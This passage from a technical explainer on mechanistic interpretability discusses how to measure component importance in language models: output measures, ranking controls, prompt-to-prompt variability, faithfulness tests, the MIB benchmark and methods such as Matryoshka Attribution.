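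A logit difference avoids this flattening but needs a contrast answer, and the choice of that answer affects the percentages. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 1 each has no share of the difference between those names, but a 37% share of the difference between "Mary" and "the". Matched prompts can miss components in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads misses any component that only establishes that the answer is a country.

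The strongest wrong answer can change during the experiment, which further complicates using the margin over it as the output measure. If an ablation lowers the logit of "the" from 15.38 to 14.38, "John" becomes the strongest wrong answer at 15.35. The margin then rises by only 0.03, although the lead of "Mary" over "the" has grown by 1.

The KL divergence between the intact and ablated predictions needs no contrast answer at all, but it hides the direction of each effect.

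A small denominator can still make the percentages unstable with any of these measures. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case on the greater-than task in Pythia-160M. Scores meant to run from 0 to 1 rose above 1.5 and fell below −0.5, even when the heads were ranked at random.

### Controls for the top of a ranking

Some head will always rank first, even if the ranking is mostly noise. Huang guarded against this by splitting the 200 copying examples in half, choosing the top five heads on one half and measuring their effects on the other. Three of the five were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last.

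On the second half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, which averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached the average of the chosen five. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a Spearman correlation of 0.974.

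The controls provide less evidence than their number suggests. Huang computed them by averaging single-head effects already measured, without removing any heads together. Because the heads rank so similarly on both halves, the top five from one half would beat random heads on the other in almost any model whose heads have unequal effects. The result shows that the ranking isn't an accident of the first 100 examples, but not that these heads specialise in copying.

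To test for specialisation, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads, so about two thirds of their effect on copying also appeared on addition, and 7.8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large. Huang had committed to reporting a single larger rerun whatever the result. In that rerun, with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, however, the chosen heads clearly affected copying more than addition, with a difference of 0.492.

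Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same lack of specialisation in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored components with two methods, relevance patching and a form of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks, then kept the components that appeared in at least half of the lists.

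With the integrated-gradients scores, removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. On most tasks, removing the task's own components did more damage than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. Comparison with a random set can therefore confirm that components matter without showing that they matter for one task in particular. Of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks.

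Individual neurons were much more specific. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did.

### Variation between prompts

Specific components don't necessarily recur across examples. In Li and Subramani's experiments, neurons listed for at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's list. For heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 89% with integrated gradients and 78% with relevance patching.

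Part of that consistency comes from the small number of candidates. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so each list has about 23 entries. The integrated-gradients lists contain almost only MLP blocks, and the model has just 26 of them. Even two random sets of 23 from those 26 blocks would share at least 20, or 87%.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much effect sizes vary across prompts. They computed the exact effect of each edge (a connection that carries one component's output to another) in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they approximated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds variation of its own.

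Suppose an edge has an average effect of 1 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average over 100 prompts is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. Using more prompts would reduce this sampling noise but not the standard deviation, which describes real differences between prompts. Huang's correlation of 0.974 compares averages over 100 examples each, so it is compatible with large differences between single examples.

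Some of these differences follow a pattern that random noise wouldn't produce. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced which earlier components cause each head to attend where it does, separately for every John-and-Mary prompt. They used 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the traces fell into two groups depending on whether the correct name came first or second, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the traces grouped by wording.

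One of GPT-2's name movers was active in both groups but received very different signals. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item of a pair. When it came first, the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive.

Zhang and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each of 100 examples per task to compare the effect of rewording a question with that of changing it. For each version, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to GPT-2 small's weights. On a subject-verb agreement task, gradients differed 13% as much between paraphrases as between separate examples. The figure was 57% for the John-and-Mary task and 81% for a task about the colours of objects. These results are for gradients rather than ablation effects, but they suggest that a score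 from one wording is more likely to hold for another on some tasks than on others.

The number of paraphrases made little difference to their own ranking method, which looks for directions that the paraphrases' gradients share. With 2 to 15 paraphrases, and three random seeds for each number, the method's top 26 heads included on average 15 or 16 of the 26 heads in the known John-and-Mary circuit. That test covers only one task, and rankings that find the same number of known heads may not find the same heads.

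### Settings and training runs

Lists of important components vary more than the scores behind them, because a small change in score can move a component across the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues compared lists of edges with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times, allowing repeats, and found an average index of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. The average was 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. The lower figure for resampled prompts is odd, since new prompts also bring sampling noise, but it is possibly because a resampled set contains only about 63% of the original prompts.

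The method's settings mattered even more in some cases. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven reasonable combinations of settings produced lists whose overlap with a typical list ranged from complete to 0.07. The overlap was lowest on the John-and-Mary task, where the lists had only 3 to 12 edges, so changing one or two edges had a large effect. The selected edges also reproduced the full model's answer on fewer than a third of the prompts, so the low overlap is partly a disagreement among poor lists. Méloux and colleagues suggest an average index of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a list stable.

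Different scoring methods can also disagree about the same example. The two methods Li and Subramani used had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The two methods' lists for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between the integrated-gradients lists for two different tasks. More prompts wouldn't resolve this disagreement, but exact ablation could show which method is closer to the measured effects.

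Retraining the model changes the components themselves. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of small GPT-style models from different random starting weights. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that also shrinks the weights, made heads more alike across copies without hurting performance.

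Similar attention patterns don't guarantee similar ablation effects, so this is indirect evidence about scores. But it means that "layer 5, head 3" may do different jobs in two copies of a model, so a ranking from one copy may not apply to the other, even if it is accurate for the first.

### The uncertainty of a single prediction

When an analyst explains one prediction and uses a fixed replacement such as zero, the ablation involves no sampling, so running it again gives the same effect, apart from rounding. When Huang repeated each of the three experiments, the result files were identical except for the time stamp.

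A confidence interval computed from other prompts describes the average effect, so the effect on a single prompt can fall far outside it. Huang's 95% interval for the average effect of the top five heads runs from 0.353 to 0.474. With 100 examples, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between examples, so an effect of 0.1 or 0.7 on any one example would not be unusual.

A single prediction's score can still be uncertain for other reasons, and each calls for a different check.

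| Source of uncertainty | What to repeat | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement values | The ablation, with new draws | Standard error |
| A mean from a limited reference set | The mean and the ablation, with resampled reference prompts | Confidence interval |
| A gradient estimate | Exact ablation of a sample of components | Typical error |
| Wording or contrast answer | The ablation, with each reasonable alternative | Range of effects |

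For example, if 15 random replacement values give effects with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is about 0.08. The range in the last row shows how far a result carries over to other wordings. It isn't a confidence interval, because the alternative wordings are not random samples of one true value. If a head has an effect of 0.5 logits on the original prompt and between 0.2 and 0.9 on its paraphrases, 0.5 is still the exact answer for the original.

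## Testing whether top-ranked components reproduce the behaviour

One can also test a ranking as a whole by running only its top components normally and substituting replacement values for all the others. If the top components really produce the output, the network should still produce it.

### Keeping the top k components

The test works as follows.

1. Rank all the components by score.
2. Keep the top k, replace all the others at once, and record the output measure m.
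3. Rescale the result so that 0 means "as bad as replacing everything" and 1 means "the same as the intact model".
4. Repeat for other values of k.

The rescaled result is the faithfulness of the kept set:

faithfulness = (m(top k) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

The table shows the test results for three rankings of the toy network's components. The last row gives the area under each curve from k = 0 to the total number of components.

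| Components kept | Single removal: B, C, A, D, E | Shapley value: D, E, A, B, C | Best possible order: D, A, B, C, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Area | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The single-removal ranking does worst because it puts D and E last, although either one restores half the output. The Shapley ranking puts both near the top, but E adds nothing once D is included, so the best order puts one early and the other later.

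An order that is good for keeping components can be bad for removing them. Removing D and A, the first two in the best order, lowers the output by only 2, because E takes over from D, whereas removing D and E lowers it by 5.

### Early scores depended on the ablation

Before 2025, researchers mostly used this kind of test on single circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the John-and-Mary circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. In the original test, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

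| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole components |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
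| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

Some of these versions gave scores so far from 100% that Wang and colleagues might have chosen a different circuit if they had used them, as Miller and colleagues point out.

A second experiment showed that the "correct" circuit depends on the ablation method even in tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a program, where the circuit should be known in advance. One of these transformers outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections supplies only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and marked down three search algorithms for missing it, although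 those algorithms relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the circuit that resampling requires, all three were perfect.

### A common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed these choices so that researchers could compare methods. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are John-and-Mary sentences, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. Each component outside the kept set takes its value from a matched prompt.

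Most of the rankings are of edges, the connections between components. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD):** the area between the curve and the line at 1. Zero is best.

CPR is calculated by keeping the edges with the highest scores, which favours those that help the correct answer. CMD is calculated by keeping the edges with the largest absolute scores, because a faithful copy of the model also needs the parts that work against the answer. The same method can therefore have a CPR far above 1 and a CMD near 0.

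The table shows the three settings in which Mueller and colleagues could run every method listed. Each cell gives CPR first, then CMD.

| How the edges were scored | GPT-2 small, John-and-Mary | Qwen-2.5, John-and-Mary | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 2.30, 0.02 | 1.21, 0.49 | 0.85, 0.36 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 1.20, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.07 |
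| Attribution patching, means | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.71, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.21 |
| Attribution patching, optimised constants | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.16 | 0.29, 0.11 |
| IG along a path between inputs | 1.85, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.02 | 1.16, 0.08 |
| IG along a path between activations | 1.82, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.01 | 0.77, 0.05 |

Exact measurement came first on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen-2.5 its CMD was far worse than that of plain attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, and the effect of replacing one edge may not predict the effect of replacing many.

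The second reason fits the toy example and may also explain why IG does well here. In Dhawan's fly model, IG along a joint path predicted the effects of single removals poorly, but this test replaces many parts together. However, a method of Li and Janson's that learns from many edges at once was not the best either, which is evidence against this explanation.

Counterfactual values usually give better results than optimised constants, most clearly on GPT-2 small, where CMD was 0.03 against 0.30. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test itself uses counterfactual replacement. For Qwen-2.5 on the John-and-Mary task, however, the CPR of counterfactual attribution patching was no better than random, while optimised constants reached 0.70.

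The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit, so rankings can be checked against that circuit in a way that doesn't depend on a replacement value. In this model, the probability that an edge in the circuit ranks above an edge outside the circuit was 0.73 with counterfactual values, 0.77 with optimised constants and 0.78 with means. The advantage of counterfactual values elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that they are better at finding the right components.

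Exact patching scored 0.28 on this model, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. Noise from using too few examples is unlikely to fully explain this, because it should move the score towards 0.5.

### Learning one order for all sizes

Matryoshka Attribution, a method from Arora and colleagues, trains a ranking directly on this test. It starts with a score of 0 for every component.

1. Draw a pair of matched prompts and a random k between 1 and one less than the number of components.
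2. Give each component a gate between 0 and 1, equal to σ(score + c). The function σ squeezes any number into that range, and c is whatever constant makes the gates add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's output set to gate × its own value + (1 − gate) × its value on the matched prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to increase the logit difference.

With five components and k = 2, every gate starts at 0.4, which is a point on the path that IG uses. As the scores diverge during training, the gates move towards 0 and 1, and each step becomes more like the test itself. A larger k raises c and therefore every gate, so the top 20 components include all of the top 10. The name refers to Russian dolls because the sets nest in the same way.

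Nesting can rule out the best set at some sizes. In the toy network, the best pair is A and D, with an output of 7, and the best trio is B, C and D, with an output of 8. The trio leaves out A, so no single order can produce both. In practice this seems to matter little. Arora and colleagues trained two older methods separately for each size, without requiring the sets to nest, and found that on average 97% and 90% of a smaller set's members were also in the larger one. Training separately for each size took about 50 times as much computation and still gave lower CPRs on the benchmark's public test set.

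The next table gives average CPRs on the benchmark's validation data when the ranked units are whole heads and MLP blocks.

| Method | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| Exact patching, restoring one component in the matched run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 |
| IG, 5 points | 0.82 |
| Conductance | 0.83 |
| Exact patching, replacing one component in the normal run | 1.15 |
| IG, 10 points | 1.30 |
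| IG, 30 points | 1.29 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, 500 steps | 2.06 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, 5,000 steps | 2.30 |

Relevance patching averaged 0.72, better than attribution patching but well below IG with enough points. Ranking components by restoring them one at a time was hardly better than ranking them at random, probably because most components do little when everything they interact with is still missing. Without training, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 1.33, about the same as IG, so its improvement over IG comes from the training.

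The gap is much larger for edges. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 5.6 in September 2026, while the runner-up averaged 1.95. It led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

Arora and colleagues also computed rank correlations between the methods. The weak gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. This matches the earlier finding that attribution patching is least reliable for MLP outputs. Exact patching and the stronger gradient methods produced rankings similar to Matryoshka Attribution's but had far lower CPRs, so fairly similar rankings can have very different CPRs.

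### What a score of 5.6 means

A faithfulness of 1 means the kept set does as well as the whole model. An average of 5.6 means the kept sets typically produced a logit difference several times larger than the model's own, so they exaggerate the model's behaviour rather than reproduce it.

This happens whenever components oppose each other. In the earlier example of one component that adds 4 and another that subtracts 3, keeping only the first gives a faithfulness of 4. The training objective encourages this because it maximises the logit difference instead of keeping it close to the original. The leaderboard result is strong evidence that the method can find the parts that promote an answer, but it isn't evidence that those parts alone account for what the model does, which is what CMD was meant to measure.

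Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR on two grounds. First, a logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others. Second, the ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the area is computed on a linear one, which gives large sets most of the weight. The six smallest sizes, up to 5% of the edges, determine only about 7% of the score. A random order scores about 0.25 merely because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%.

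Their alternative, compactness, is the share of prompts on which the model, using only the kept components, still scores the right answer above the matched prompt's answer. This share is averaged over set sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small sets count as much as large ones, and it can't exceed 1.

On this measure, most of Matryoshka Attribution's advantage disappears. For whole components, the validation averages were 0.48 for Matryoshka Attribution and 0.47 for ten-point IG. For edges, they were 0.83 for Matryoshka Attribution and 0.93 for five-point IG, which favours IG, although its CPR was only 1.56 against 6.59. Compactness, like accuracy, is a coarse measure. Drawing small values of k more often during training improves it but lowers CPR somewhat.

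### Heads and neurons ranked together

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) passes the answer token's unembedding direction backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction that arrives there. This takes one forward and one backward pass and needs no matched prompt.

One study ranked the attention heads and MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested the ranking by removing the top-ranked components and, separately, by keeping only those components. It replaced removed components with zeros. Disruption is the correct token's remaining probability as more top-ranked components are removed, and recovery is the probability that returns as more of them are kept. Each score is the area under its curve, scaled so that the intact model scores 100. The total score is recovery minus disruption.

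| Ranking | Total, factual prompts | Total, John-and-Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.78 | 5.69 |
| Neurons by size of activation | 27.21 | 26.66 |
| All parts by length of their contribution | 67.19 | 65.01 |
| Attribution patching | 81.39 | 84.39 |
| Attention heads by size of activation | 92.77 | 92.92 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 123.50 | 86.87 |

Ranking heads by activation size came second on factual prompts and first on the John-and-Mary task. That ranking doesn't use the answer, so it would be the same for "Mary" as for "John". Its success suggests that the test partly measures which parts a network needs to function at all when the rest are set to zero. The disruption half of the test hardly distinguishes the methods, since every ranking except the random one scored below 1.

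Jantsch and colleagues defend their method's result on the John-and-Mary task with the shape of its curve. The probability of the right name rose above 140% of its normal value when about 0.001% of the components were restored, then fell as components that opposed that name were restored. This is a fair argument that the method finds helpful components early, but the same overshoot inflates CPR.

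They also compared their scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 heads on 200 John-and-Mary prompts. The two lists of the 20 most important heads had 14 heads in common. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but only 0.39 among all heads, because about 900 of them have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise.

### Why a good order doesn't give percentages

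Faithfulness depends only on which components are kept, so any two lists of scores that rank the components in the same order get the same result. For example, scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 give the first component 33% of the total, while scores of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 give it 52%. A faithfulness test cannot show which percentage is right, and for Matryoshka Attribution the total is arbitrary anyway.

A good order may have to give equal components different ranks. D and E do exactly the same job in the toy network, and the Shapley value gives each 25% of the output. The best order puts one first and the other last. This helps someone who wants a small working set, but it doesn't mean that the first contributed more than the last.

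The increases along the curve don't recover the sizes either, because they come from only one of the 120 orders that the Shapley value averages over. In that order, C gets all the credit for its joint effect with B only because it comes later in the list.

Passing credit back through the network does not by itself preserve the total. Layer-wise target propagation loses about 2.3% of the credit at each layer on factual prompts. At the input, the normalised gap between the summed scores and the answer's logit is 0.73, where 0 would be an exact match. Gradient times input has a larger gap of 1.01.

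Most of these results also describe a whole task rather than individual predictions. Matryoshka Attribution learns one score per component for an entire dataset, and Arora and colleagues leave scores for individual examples to future work. Averages can hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the John-and-Mary circuit was faithful on average, but faithfulness scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores were consistently higher for one order of the two names than for the other.

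To explain a single answer, an analyst can rank the components for that prompt and run the test on it alone. With fixed replacement values, testing ten set sizes takes only about ten extra forward passes. If the top 20 heads restore 95% of the logit difference, they are enough for this answer under this replacement. A different set of 20 might also be enough, and the test doesn't show how much each head contributes to the 95%.
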